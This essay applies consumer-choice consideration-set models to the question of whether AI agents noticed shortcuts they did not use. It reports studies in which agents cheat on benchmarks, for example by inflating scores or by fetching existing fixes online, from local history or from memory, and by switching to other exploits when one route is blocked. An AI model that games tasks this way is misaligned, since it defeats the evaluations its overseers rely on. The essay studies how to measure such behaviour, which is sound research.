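# Consideration Sets and Whether an Agent Noticed the Option It Did Not Take

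## What a consideration set is, and why an unused option has three explanations

A consideration set is the group of options that a chooser actually compares before choosing, and it is usually much smaller than the group of available options. Marketing researchers and economists use the idea to separate which products a buyer considered from which of those the buyer liked best, because a purchase record doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who never buys a certain cereal may dislike it, or may never have walked down that aisle. The same doubt arises about AI agents, which are language models that run commands and operate software over many steps to finish a task. An agent sometimes leaves a shortcut unused, where a shortcut is an effective but harmful or rule-breaking way to reach its assigned goal. If the agent considered the shortcut and rejected it, it may well reject the next one. If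 the shortcut never occurred to it, its past behavior is little evidence of what it will do when it notices one.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, deliberately built a case of this kind, though with a shortcut that broke no rule. They took AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday digital chores by sending commands to simulated apps, and added a command called "solution" that returns the complete answer to the task, as its help text states. In one run, an agent using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model had to message the user's roommates and friends who have no account with Venmo, a payment app. It listed the available commands and copied the list into its reasoning, where "solution" appeared between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app. It then chose the phone app, read that app's help page, looked up how to search the contacts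 and moved on to logging in. It did not try "solution". Across all AppWorld runs, the help text appeared in 97.54% and the model called the command in 0.53%.

Engländer and colleagues treat use of the command as desirable because they want to measure curiosity. When a shortcut breaks a rule, the agent has another reason not to use it, so an unused shortcut is harder to interpret. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted score-inflating shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents left them unused in 42.9% of runs. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 20.8%, largely because that figure includes runs in which it never engaged with the task. In the runs where it did engage, the rate was 46.8%.

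### Could not, would not, never thought of it

An agent that doesn't use a working shortcut may be unable to use it, unwilling to use it, or unaware of it. These three cases look the same in a log of final actions. They start to differ once something brings the shortcut to the agent's attention, such as a user's remark, an error message or a file found in a search.

If the agent cannot use the shortcut, drawing its attention to the shortcut changes little. The agent either tries and fails or does not try because it lacks the access or the skill, and even a direct order produces few successes. If the agent is unwilling, merely mentioning the shortcut does not change its behavior either, though an order might override its reluctance. If the agent had never thought of the shortcut, mentioning it should make the agent use it more often, up to the rate it would have chosen if it had had the shortcut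 in mind all along.

That last rate could be anything, including zero. An agent can overlook a shortcut that it would have refused anyway, and then mentioning the shortcut doesn't change how often the agent uses it. So a jump in use after a mention is decent evidence that the agent had been overlooking the shortcut, but a lack of change doesn't show that the agent had been considering and refusing it.

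Engländer and colleagues tested two of the three explanations. To look for refusal, they had a second language model read what the agent wrote after the shortcut appeared, in runs where the agent did not use it. In the AppWorld runs of gpt-oss-120b, this judge found no case where the agent suspected a trap, and only 0.7% where it said it preferred to solve the task itself. To look for inability, they used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the shortcut was a script in the agent's working folder. The agent used the script in 37% of runs at baseline and in 95% when the instructions told it to find the script and run it. Inability therefore explains little of the gap on Terminal-Bench. They report no such test for AppWorld, but the shortcut there is one documented command, and the model could almost certainly run it because it issues others of the same form throughout the task.

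A third arm of the Terminal-Bench test comes closest to testing whether the agent noticed the script. When the script first came into view, the agent received a message to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The message did not point to the script. Use rose from 37% to 53%, as expected if the agent had been overlooking the script in some runs. But the script came into view in about 81% of baseline runs, and if that share held, the agent still did not use it in roughly a third of the runs that received the message. The experiment does not show whether the agent was unwilling to use the script in those runs or still had not recognized it as something it could use.

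### Where the idea comes from

In 1969 John Howard and Jagdish Sheth used the term "evoked set" for the brands that a buyer considers when contemplating a purchase. In 1975 Narayana and Markin divided the other brands a buyer knows into an inert set, which the buyer has never seriously evaluated, and an inept set, which the buyer has ruled out, for instance after a bad experience. The current term, "consideration set", dates from a 1977 paper by Peter Wright and Fredrick Barbour on buyers who decide in phases, first cutting the list with a few simple criteria and then comparing the remaining brands in detail.

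*Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice* (Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1991) later arranged these ideas as nested sets. The outermost set contains everything that any consumer could buy under any circumstances, which is too wide for most purposes. The more useful starting point is the menu, which contains all the options open to this chooser, whether or not the chooser notices them. The AppWorld agent's menu includes calling "solution".

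The awareness set is the part of the menu that the chooser knows of and believes suited to the goal, whether or not those options come to mind at the time. A shopper's awareness set comes mostly from long-term memory, although Shocker and colleagues allow it to include brands the shopper finds on the shelf. For an agent, the nearest equivalents would be what the network retained from training and the text in its context. The consideration set is smaller still, containing only the options that the chooser compares on a particular occasion. It can change during the choice. For example, a shopper may think of a shop with rude staff and drop it with hardly any thought.

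The default is what the chooser does if it considers nothing else. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) study Medicare Part D, the American scheme for prescription-drug insurance, where more than 90% of members stay with the plan they already have. They may like their plan, they may want to avoid the trouble of adjusting to another, or they may not have looked at the others. An agent's default is usually to follow the official workflow, and sometimes to give up.

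Nobody observes a consideration set directly, so it is reasonable to ask whether people have them. Shocker and colleagues collected evidence suggesting that they do. Across many product categories, the typical shopper considered three to six brands. In one analysis by John Hauser, knowing the consideration set accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in what people chose, and a model of their preferences accounted for the other 22%. The most telling result came from Prakash Nedungadi, who prompted people with some brands and not others. The prompts changed which brands people chose but not how they evaluated them, so liking alone did not determine the choice. Nedungadi had two doubts that also apply to agents. He was unsure whether people store the sets in memory or construct them on the spot, and whether the term means anything to the people researchers ask.

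### The two-stage formula

Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, supplied the mathematics. Take any option j. Over many choices, the share of times that choosers pick it is

s(j) = Σ π(C) × s*(j | C), summed over every consideration set C that contains j.

Here π(C) is the probability that the chooser considers exactly the options in C, and s*(j | C) is the conditional choice probability, the chance that the chooser picks j from that set. The notation is close to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's, who also put the default into every set. In a population of shoppers, each share is a fraction of people. A language model often acts differently when it repeats a task, so for an agent each share can be a fraction of attempts at the same task.

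Suppose an agent has a default route, a shortcut and one other honest method. In 10% of runs it considers only the default and the shortcut, and takes the shortcut in half of those runs. In 30% it considers all three and takes the shortcut in a fifth of those runs. In the remaining 60% it does not consider the shortcut, so those runs add nothing to the sum. The shortcut's share is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. An observer who only counts actions can measure this 11%, but cannot tell how often the agent considered the shortcut or how often it chose the shortcut after considering it.

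Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, explain that a standard choice model will generally misestimate people's preferences if it includes options they never considered, no matter how much data there is. Such a model leaves out the first stage, so it treats every option a person overlooked as one they saw and rejected.

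Including the first stage also makes the model harder to work with, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added option. Twenty options besides the default give over a million sets. Researchers therefore restrict how the sets form. Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation*, tied the sets to constraints on the individual, such as the longest walk to an underground station that a commuter will accept. They treated those constraints as random because the analyst cannot observe them. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2012), by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, gives each option its own fixed probability of entering the set, called its consideration probability and written φ. The chooser then takes the considered option it likes best.

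The constraint-based models do not distinguish between an option someone cannot take and one they did not notice. "Drive to work" is missing from the consideration set of a commuter who has no driving licence, and also from that of a commuter who forgot about the car. This is often acceptable in economics, but anyone who applies these models to agents and wants to tell an incapable agent from an oblivious one has to establish ability separately, for example by ordering the agent to use the shortcut.

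### Why a 2% rate settles nothing

In a simple case, the agent always considers a default and is able to use one shortcut. Only one consideration set then contains the shortcut, so the formula for its rate of use reduces to φ × s*. Each row below exactly fits a record in which the agent uses the shortcut in 20 of 1,000 runs.

| Consideration probability (φ) | Chance of taking it once considered (s*) | Runs in which the agent considers it | Runs in which the agent uses it | Uses if the agent considered it in every run |
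|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 500 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The top row describes an agent that rarely notices the shortcut but always takes it when it does, and the bottom row describes one that always notices it but nearly always declines. A hint pointing out the shortcut would make the first agent use it every time but would not change the second agent's behaviour. Running the task another million times would estimate the 2% rate to several decimal places without favouring either row. The rate establishes only that neither φ nor s* can be below 0.02, since neither can exceed 1.

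An assumption can break the tie. Manzini and Mariotti's model, for example, assumes that preferences are fixed. If the agent always considers the official route but sometimes takes the shortcut, it must prefer the shortcut. It therefore takes the shortcut whenever it considers it, and φ is 2%. This result matches the top row only because the assumption excluded the others in advance. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that if consideration may vary in any way at all, choices alone cannot determine the quantities in the formula. Under suitable restrictions, choices from many different menus can determine them.

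The last column of the table also depends on s* staying the same when the agent considers the shortcut more often, which it may not. An agent might look for shortcuts only when the official route has failed, which happens in 20 runs of 1,000, and take the shortcut each time out of need. Those 20 runs would match the top row exactly. Yet if someone pointed out the shortcut in the other 980 runs, where the official route was working, the agent might ignore it every time. Consideration and preference are correlated in such an agent, but the common models assume, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge, that the unobserved causes of the two are unrelated.

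It is even harder to tell why an agent rarely takes the shortcut if it may also be unable to carry it out. An agent that can carry out the shortcut in 10% of runs, considers it in 40% of those, and takes it in half of the runs where it considers it also takes it in 2% of all runs.

### Four things "noticed" can mean

For agents, "considered" and "noticed" are not interchangeable, because "noticed" has at least four meanings and a single run can satisfy some of them but not others.

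In the weakest sense, the agent noticed the shortcut if the help text was in its input. A stronger sense requires that the network encoded the information, so that its internal activity carried some trace of the command and what it does. A still stronger sense requires that the agent treated the command as a possible next step rather than just another line in a list. The strongest sense requires that it weighed that step against the alternatives.

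In the Venmo run, the help text was in the input, and the network must have encoded at least the command's name, because the agent wrote it out. But in its reasoning, the agent never treats the command as a possible step or compares it with the phone app.

The rate of "noticing" also depends heavily on which meaning is used. Among the AppWorld runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the command but did not use it, the judge found no mention of it in 78.3%, a mention without any plan to use it in 21.0%, and a stated preference for the agent's own approach in 0.7%. When the few runs in which the agent used the command are included, the noticing rate is 97.5% if the command only has to be present in the input, about 22% if the agent has to mention or use it, and about 1% if the agent has to weigh it, even if every use counts as weighing. None of these figures measures encoding. The judge read only the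 agent's written reasoning in the three turns after each appearance of the command, so the network could have encoded the command without any sign of it in that text.

Engländer and colleagues switch between the meanings. They report that agents proceed as if the observation had never occurred, and a few lines later that agents "habitually decide to ignore it". Deciding to ignore something is a form of weighing, but their judge found almost no weighing.

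In the choice models, considering an option means weighing it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use "attention", "awareness" and "consideration" as synonyms, meaning that an option is in the set from which the consumer picks the best. They assume that the consumer sees everything relevant about each option in that set. An option that the network encoded but did nothing further with is outside the consideration set.

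So "the agent did not consider the shortcut" is a fairly weak claim. It can be true even if the agent's network held a full description of the shortcut, as long as the network never turned it into a plan. "The agent never represented the shortcut" is a much stronger claim, because it means the network held no trace of the shortcut. Neither a low rate of use nor a transcript that doesn't mention the shortcut can establish that. The weaker claim is also true of an agent that immediately rejects every rule-breaking idea, as a shopper rules out the shop with the rude staff. That agent has a low φ, just like one that never had the idea, but its reason for not taking the shortcut is much closer to "would not" than to "never thought of it".

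## What can be learned by adding and removing options

Changing the menu can sometimes separate φ from s*, which repeating the task with the same menu cannot do. Suppose an agent never uses a certain shortcut, and a researcher deletes the shortcut and runs the task again. The deletion should make no difference if the agent had never noticed the shortcut, so if the agent now behaves differently, it had probably noticed.

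Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, turned this intuition into a theorem about choosers who always pick the same option from the same menu. They put a single condition on attention. Write Γ(S) for the consideration set that a chooser forms from the menu S. They call Γ an attention filter if

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

Deleting an option that the chooser was not considering does not change the consideration set. The chooser chooses the option it ranks highest in that set, and its ranking never changes.

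Suppose the chooser picks y from the full menu but picks something else once x is removed. The same consideration set would have produced the same pick, so the set must have changed. Under the condition, removing x can change the set only if x was in it, so the chooser must have noticed x. Because the chooser picked y while considering x, it prefers y to x.

Removing an option that an agent rejects can change its choice if noticing that option leads it to look for others. Suppose an agent has a slow official workflow, an administrator's script that it is not allowed to run, and a fast, permitted tool buried in the documentation. The agent sees the script, searches the documentation for alternatives, finds the tool and uses it. Without the script, it doesn't search, so it uses the slow workflow. The agent never runs the script, but removing the script changes its choice, so it had considered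 the script and preferred the tool. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a shopper searches the whole shop only when the two products in plain view are hard to choose between.

For people, the condition is fairly mild. A shopper who doesn't know that a certain laptop exists cannot react when it sells out. The condition also holds for shoppers who look only at the three cheapest suppliers and for those who work out rationally which products are worth inspecting.

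### Proving an oversight

Several deletions together can also show that a chooser overlooked something. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a customer who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. She ranks four products A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The first aisle holds two products, and the shop puts C and D there whenever it has them. B and D are too bulky to share an aisle, and A goes there only if there is a place left over.

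When everything is in stock, the customer sees C and D and buys C. When D sells out, B moves into the first aisle and she buys B. When C sells out as well, A moves in and she buys A. Removing D changed her choice from C to B, so an observer who sees only her purchases can infer that she had noticed D and prefers C to it. Removing C changed her choice from B to A, so she had noticed C and prefers B to it. She therefore prefers B to D. When the shop has only B and D, she buys D, so the observer can conclude that she overlooked B. An observer without a theory of attention would see that she never buys B while D is on sale and wrongly conclude that she prefers D to B.

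The same reasoning could in principle show that an agent overlooked an option. If its choices from other menus showed that it prefers a shortcut to the official workflow, then it must have missed the shortcut whenever it followed the workflow with the shortcut available.

### No change is ambiguous

Far more often, removing an unchosen option does not change the choice. A chooser whose choices never change in this way may weigh every option and have a settled ranking, or may look only at the option it picks. Masatlioglu and colleagues concede that in this situation choices reveal neither preference nor attention.

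The deletion test has a serious gap for rule-breaking shortcuts. Deleting a shortcut would not change the behavior of an agent that considers it in every run and firmly refuses it, because the agent loses only an option it was never going to take. The test detects a refusal only if considering the shortcut also affected what else the agent considered.

Even when adding an option changes what people choose, attention may not be the reason. In the decoy effect, people who choose product A over product B switch to B when a slightly worse version of B is added to the menu. On the attention theory, they noticed the worse version and it drew their attention to B. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that the decoy may instead give people a reason to like B more, which would change their ranking rather than their attention. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) matches several other models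 of choice to special cases of limited attention, so choices that fit an attention explanation will often fit a different one as well.

### From changed choices to rates

How often an agent picks each option over repeated attempts gives more information than a single pick. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* models a chooser that considers each option with a fixed probability φ, independently of the others, and takes the default only if it considers nothing else.

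Suppose the menu contains an honest route h and a shortcut x, and the default is giving up. The agent gives up only if it misses both h and x, which happens with probability (1 − φ(h)) × (1 − φ(x)). If a researcher deletes x, the agent gives up with probability 1 − φ(h). Dividing the first expression by the second leaves 1 − φ(x), so

φ(x) = 1 − P(default, full menu) / P(default, menu without x).

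Any further option multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out. The formula depends on how often noticing x kept the agent from giving up, not on the share of attempts in which the agent uses x.

Removing x also shows whether the agent prefers x or h. If it prefers x, then in some attempts it chose x when it would otherwise have chosen h, so h's share rises once x is gone. If it prefers h, then x never displaced h, so h's share stays the same.

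Suppose two agents both notice the honest route in 90% of attempts and use the shortcut in 5%. One, the eager agent, prefers the shortcut but notices it in only 5% of attempts. The other, the reluctant agent, notices the shortcut in half of attempts but prefers the honest route. It therefore uses the shortcut only when it notices the shortcut and misses the honest route, which happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of attempts.

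| Agent and menu | Shortcut | Honest route | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager agent, full menu | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| Reluctant agent, full menu | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Either agent, shortcut deleted | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The formula gives φ = 1 − 0.095/0.10 = 0.05 for the eager agent and 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 for the reluctant one. If mentioning the shortcut made both agents consider it every time, and nothing else changed, the eager agent would use it in 100% of attempts and the reluctant agent in 10%.

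Although the two agents already differ in the full menu, the deletion is still needed because the eager agent's three shares also fit an agent that prefers the honest route, notices it in 85.5% of attempts, and notices the shortcut in about 34.5%. Deleting the shortcut rules that agent out, because its honest share would stay at 0.855, while the eager agent's rises to 0.90.

The estimate needs a lot of data because it divides one small share by another. With 1,000 attempts on each menu, the eager agent's φ of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to distinguish it from 0.50 but not from 0.20.

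The model is at least testable. It implies that deleting x multiplies the share of every option ranked below x by the same factor and leaves the other shares unchanged. For the eager agent, the shares of the honest route and the default both grow by a factor of 1.053. If the default's share had grown by 10% and the honest route's by 3%, no values of φ would fit, and the researcher would have to reject the model.

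### The agent that would rather give up

The calculation worked for the reluctant agent because that agent prefers the shortcut to giving up. The model assumes that every option is preferred to giving up. This is reasonable for a shopper who can always leave the shop empty-handed, but for an agent facing a forbidden shortcut, it is close to assuming the answer.

A scrupulous agent might think of the shortcut in half its attempts but would rather give up than use it. It takes the honest route 90% of the time and gives up 10% of the time, with or without the shortcut. The formula returns φ = 1 − 0.10/0.10 = 0, as it would for an agent that never had the idea. An agent never chooses an option it ranks below the default, so its choices contain no information about how often it considers that option.

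Deleting the shortcut also teaches the researcher nothing when the official workflow is the default and the shortcut is the only alternative. The agent then has only the workflow left, so it follows it in 100% of runs. For the agent that uses the shortcut in 2% of runs, the formula gives 1 − 0.98/1 = 0.02, which is the rate of use the researcher already had.

Manzini and Mariotti describe another way to read φ, in which the chooser notices everything but its tastes vary between occasions. With probability φ(x) it is "in the mood" for x, and otherwise it would rather have the default. This chooser produces the same choice shares as the inattentive one in every menu. They suggest that the two would react differently if a waiter brought the wrong dish. A diner who had overlooked a better dish would be pleased to get it, while one who was not in the mood for it would be annoyed. For the eager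 agent, then, 0.05 could be either the share of attempts in which it notices the shortcut or the share in which it is willing to cheat.

Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, finds a related problem. When the menu stays fixed and the appeal of the options varies only within limits, an option that people fail to consider looks the same as one they dislike very strongly. Allen lists changing the menu among the possible remedies, but also notes that Manzini and Mariotti's model is formally a random utility model, in which people consider everything and their tastes vary. Manzini and Mariotti's published article proves that choices uniquely determine φ and the ranking, but only within their model, which already attributes the variation in choices to attention.

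Two more assumptions matter for agents. The first is that φ stays the same in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if φ can vary freely with the menu, any choice frequencies fit any ranking. The second is that the chooser can end up with the default. If it instead starts over whenever it notices nothing, the choice frequencies from a menu of two options fit either ranking of the two. An agent could behave this way if software keeps prompting it until it submits an answer.

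### Looser assumptions, weaker conclusions

The random attention model, which Matias Cattaneo and others published in 2020, keeps the fixed ranking but drops the assumption that each option has its own constant φ. It requires only that removing an option never lowers the probability of any consideration set that did not contain it. This condition extends the attention filter to agents whose attention varies randomly.

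Suppose an agent uses the honest route in 90% of attempts when a shortcut is present and in 70% when it is absent. Manzini and Mariotti's model rules this out, because in that model removing one option never makes the agent choose another less often. The random attention model allows it. In that model, attempts in which the agent considers the honest route but not the shortcut cannot become less common when the shortcut is removed. The 20-point fall must therefore come from attempts in which the agent considered the shortcut and chose the honest route anyway, so the agent noticed and rejected the shortcut in at least 20% of attempts when it was present. If the honest share had stayed level or risen, the model would not have supported any conclusion about the shortcut.

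*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) gives evidence on whether real choosers satisfy any of these conditions. In its online experiment, 2,135 people made 12,297 choices among gambles. Together they faced every possible menu, which matters because a model can fit some menus and fail on the rest. Every menu included a default that was worse than the other options. To understand those other options, participants had to do a small mental task. The experiment varied the task's difficulty across three levels while keeping the menu the same.

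As the task got harder, people behaved less as if they had considered every option. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that incomplete consideration may have led 3.76% of people to a worse option at the easiest level, 17.34% at the middle level and 24.07% at the hardest. A standard model in which people consider every option and differ only in taste did not fit people's choices at the middle level or when the three levels were pooled.

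The data also rejected Manzini and Mariotti's model, extended so that people's tastes could differ, at the easy and middle levels, but not at the hardest. The data did not reject a more flexible rule, logit attention, at any of the three levels. Logit attention gives each possible consideration set a weight, and the chance of a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets that the menu allows. Noticing one option can then make noticing another more or less likely. A flexible rule is harder to reject, so this result is only modest evidence for it. The failure of independent attention at two of the three levels is more worrying, because the formula for φ assumes independence. Agents may well violate that assumption too, since an agent that has started looking for one loophole is probably more likely to find others.

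### Good predictions from a model without preferences

Accurate prediction of choices is poor evidence that a model correctly describes how customers choose from their consideration sets. *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) presents a model in which customers form a consideration set but have no preferences among the options in it, so they pick one at random with equal chances. On real grocery sales, this model predicted about as well as much richer models, including some that contain it as a special case.

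Their model also fits both agents in the table, but with different values of φ from the earlier formula. For the reluctant agent, 90% of attempts in the model involve only the honest route, 5% only the shortcut and 5% neither. These percentages reproduce every share, with and without the shortcut, but they give a φ of 0.05 instead of 0.50. For the eager agent, the model gives a φ of 0.095 instead of 0.05.

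A third menu can distinguish the two models. If a researcher removes the honest route and leaves the shortcut, Manzini and Mariotti's model predicts that the reluctant agent will use the shortcut in 50% of attempts, while the model without preferences predicts 5%. More generally, Akchen and Mitrofanov show that in their model, adding the shortcut must reduce the probability of choosing the honest route by exactly as much as adding the honest route reduces the probability of choosing the shortcut. Testing this requires removing each option in turn, not only the shortcut.

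### Irrelevant options move a model's answers

A researcher can vary an AI system's menu as often as the budget allows, but it is harder to establish whether the system meets the conditions on attention. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) provide useful evidence in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, although they tested a classifier and not an agent. Jev, the hosted service they tested, takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. They examined whether adding a third option changes the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis code in advance and made 299,463 calls, many of them about the intent behind a bank customer's message.

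Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the original two options. Even a news topic, which has nothing to do with a bank customer's request and received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.25 in one direction or the other. Rajput and colleagues had already subtracted the variation between identical calls from this figure. Options that resembled one of the original two shifted the odds somewhat more, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.4.

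Manzini and Mariotti's model can't easily explain this result. If adding an option shifts the odds between the original options by a quarter, but the new option is almost never chosen, then one of the original options must have become more likely to be chosen, which the model forbids. The random attention model allows this, but it would imply that Jev seriously considered a news topic as the reason for a bank customer's message and rejected it. A simpler explanation is that the extra words changed the network's calculation without Jev ever considering them as an answer. If so, Jev violates the attention filter condition, and a change in its choice after an option is added does not show that it considered that option.

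Agents probably have the same problem, and perhaps a worse one. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small Qwen language model that read all the options in its prompt, much as an agent reads a list of commands. Adding one option typically shifted its odds by a factor of 2 to 3. The odds hardly changed in a different small model that scored each option separately, but few agents work that way. So if an agent's behavior changes after a researcher deletes a line describing a shortcut, the researcher should also delete an irrelevant line of similar length and measure how much the behavior changes then. Only the difference between the two effects could be evidence of consideration.

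### Blocking one exploit raised attempts at others

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, came closer to removing a real shortcut from agents. They gave three open models programming tasks from two benchmarks, and a panel of three language models judged from the logs whether each run included an attempt to obtain an existing solution instead of writing one. The panel sorted the attempts into four kinds: getting the solution online, finding it in the project's local version history, reproducing it from memory of the training data, and everything else. In half of the conditions, Ludwig and colleagues switched off network access so that agents could not get solutions online.

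These are the percentages of runs with each kind of attempt on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks, under the standard instructions. The first number in each cell is with network access and the second is without.

| Model | Online | Local history | Memory | Other | Any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.2 → 25.4 | 33.8 → 38.0 | 27.3 → 43.6 | 14.1 → 27.4 | 60.7 → 58.7 |
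| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.3 → 57.7 | 18.2 → 31.3 | 24.1 → 43.9 | 20.3 → 37.2 | 84.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.8 → 66.1 | 19.8 → 38.7 | 32.8 → 57.2 | 33.9 → 54.8 | 90.1 → 91.0 |

Blocking the online route barely reduced attempts to use it, and attempts at every other kind of exploit rose for all three models. The same happened on the second benchmark, DeepSWE, though some of the increases there were tiny. The share of runs with any attempt hardly changed, so the agents were mostly trying more kinds of exploit per run. In runs with an attempt, Qwen went from roughly 1.7 kinds to 2.4. Some of these numbers are uncertain. Two of the researchers checked a sample of Qwen's runs without network access, and in 87% of them they agreed with the panel about whether there had been an attempt. In most of the disagreements, the panel had seen an attempt where the human had not.

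The experiment does not meet the conditions for revealed attention. The theorem applies when the deleted option is one the chooser was not taking, but the online route was the favorite for GLM and Qwen. The models of choice also assume one choice per attempt, whereas these agents often tried several exploits in a single run. Finally, the models assume that the chooser considers only options on the menu. Ludwig and colleagues had cleaned the local history beforehand, and no attempt to find a solution there succeeded, so the agents were considering an option that did not exist.

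The most damaging problem is that the agents could learn from the block. Masatlioglu and colleagues make an exception to their argument for menus that themselves convey information, and a failed connection conveys information. The agent learns that one route is closed and has a reason to look for another, so the φ of the other routes may then rise. Manzini and Mariotti's formula cannot account for this, because it assumes that φ is the same with and without the block.

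A low rate of attempts can still be misleading. Qwen searched the local history in about a fifth of its runs with the network on, and nearly twice as often with it off. A developer who saw only the first rate might have taken it as a measure of how inclined Qwen was to search there. The rates fit two explanations equally well: Qwen may have had the local history in mind all along and kept it in reserve, or it may have thought of it only after the online route failed.

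## What can be learned by changing the costs of options

Researchers can also keep every option and change what the options cost. Outside experiments, menus seldom vary enough for the deletion methods to work, but prices change often, and Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use those changes to estimate consideration. For an agent, the cost could be minutes of waiting, commands to run or credits from a budget.

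A customer's insurer could raise its premium by $100, or every rival could cut its premium by $100. Both changes alter the price difference between the customer's plan and the others by the same amount, so a customer who compares all the plans is equally likely to switch in either case. A customer who looks at other plans only when the current one gets worse will react to the first change and miss the second.

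### Why full consideration makes price effects symmetric

Call the default option 0 and some other option j. If the default becomes slightly more expensive, j gains the people who had only just preferred the default to j. If j becomes slightly more expensive instead, the default gains the people who had only just preferred j. For very small price changes these two groups are equally large, so the two gains match. Among people who consider the whole menu,

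∂s*(j)/∂p(0) = ∂s*(0)/∂p(j).

Here p is a price, s* is an option's share among these people, and ∂s*(j)/∂p(0) is the rate at which j's share changes as the default's price rises.

This argument holds only if a dollar matters equally whichever option a person takes. Standard choice models usually assume this, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that it is a substantive assumption.

### A default that wakes people up

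In their simplest model, people are either "asleep", in which case they take the default without looking at anything else, or awake, in which case they compare the whole menu. The probability of being awake, μ, depends only on the default's price. The shares are then

s(0) = 1 − μ + μ × s*(0)

s(j) = μ × s*(j).

A higher default price affects j's share in two ways. Some people who were already awake switch to j, and some people who were asleep wake up and choose j:

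∂s(j)/∂p(0) = μ × ∂s*(j)/∂p(0) + ∂μ/∂p(0) × s*(j).

A higher price for j wakes nobody, so it has only the first kind of effect:

∂s(0)/∂p(j) = μ × ∂s*(0)/∂p(j).

By symmetry, the terms that begin with μ are equal. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore leaves only ∂μ/∂p(0) × s*(j), which is the contribution of the newly awake. Dividing by j's share, μ × s*(j), removes the unknown s*(j) and gives

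∂log μ/∂p(0) = [∂s(j)/∂p(0) − ∂s(0)/∂p(j)] / s(j).

The left side is the proportional change in consideration, and a researcher can measure everything on the right from choices and prices.

Suppose 10% of customers choose plan j. Raising the default's price increases j's share at a rate of 5 percentage points per $100, and raising j's price increases the default's share at a rate of 2 points per $100. The formula gives (0.05 − 0.02)/0.10 = 0.3, so the share of customers who compare plans rises at a rate of 30% per $100 increase in the default's price. A $10 increase would therefore raise that share by about 3%, for example from 20% to about 20.6%. Of the 5 points per $100 that j gains, 2 come from customers who were already comparing plans and 3 from customers who have just started.

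The formula gives changes in μ but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone wakes up if the default becomes expensive enough, and work backwards from there. If log μ rises by 1.2 between today's price and that extreme, μ today is e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. If only half of people would ever wake up, the same rise would imply a μ of 0.15.

They propose checking this assumption by testing whether price effects become symmetric at very high default prices. But symmetry there would only show that consideration has stopped rising, which could happen at 50% as well as at 100%. Assuming that μ follows a logistic curve reduces the data needed to two default prices, but it also assumes a ceiling of 100%.

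### Giving each option its own consideration probability

People who wake up may still overlook most of the menu, and an agent whose official workflow fails may still miss the shortcut. The second model therefore uses independent φs, as Manzini and Mariotti's does, but lets each one depend on that option's price. The chooser always considers the default, and for the other options,

∂log φ(j)/∂p(j) = [∂s(0)/∂p(j) − ∂s(j)/∂p(0)] / [s(0) − s̄(0)],

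where s̄(0) is the default's share when j is so expensive that nobody takes it. Pricing an option out of reach has the same effect on choices here as deleting it, so the denominator measures how much of the default's share j takes away.

For example, an agent might follow the official workflow in 90% of runs, and in 95% when the shortcut is so long that the agent never uses it. The denominator is then 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05. If the workflow's share rises at a rate of 0.03 per ten commands added to the shortcut, and the shortcut's share rises at a rate of 0.01 per ten commands added to the workflow, the numerator is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. The result is 0.02/(−0.05) = −0.4 per ten commands, so φ falls by about 4% for each command added to the shortcut.

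Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also combine the two models, so that people may not look beyond the default, and may miss some options even when they do. With five options besides the default, the combined model has to explain 15 pairs of price effects using only six unknown rates at which attention changes with price, so the extra pairs can show if the model is wrong. An agent with only an official workflow and a shortcut provides one pair for two unknowns. A researcher could not tell whether a slower workflow prompted the agent to look for alternatives or a longer shortcut made the agent less likely to notice it.

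### A test with known consideration sets

To test whether the method gives correct results, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl ran an experiment that controlled which options people could consider. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had each student make 50 choices (7,450 in total) among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and students had to look at it for at least ten seconds. One of each student's choices then counted, and the student received that item and the rest of the $25.

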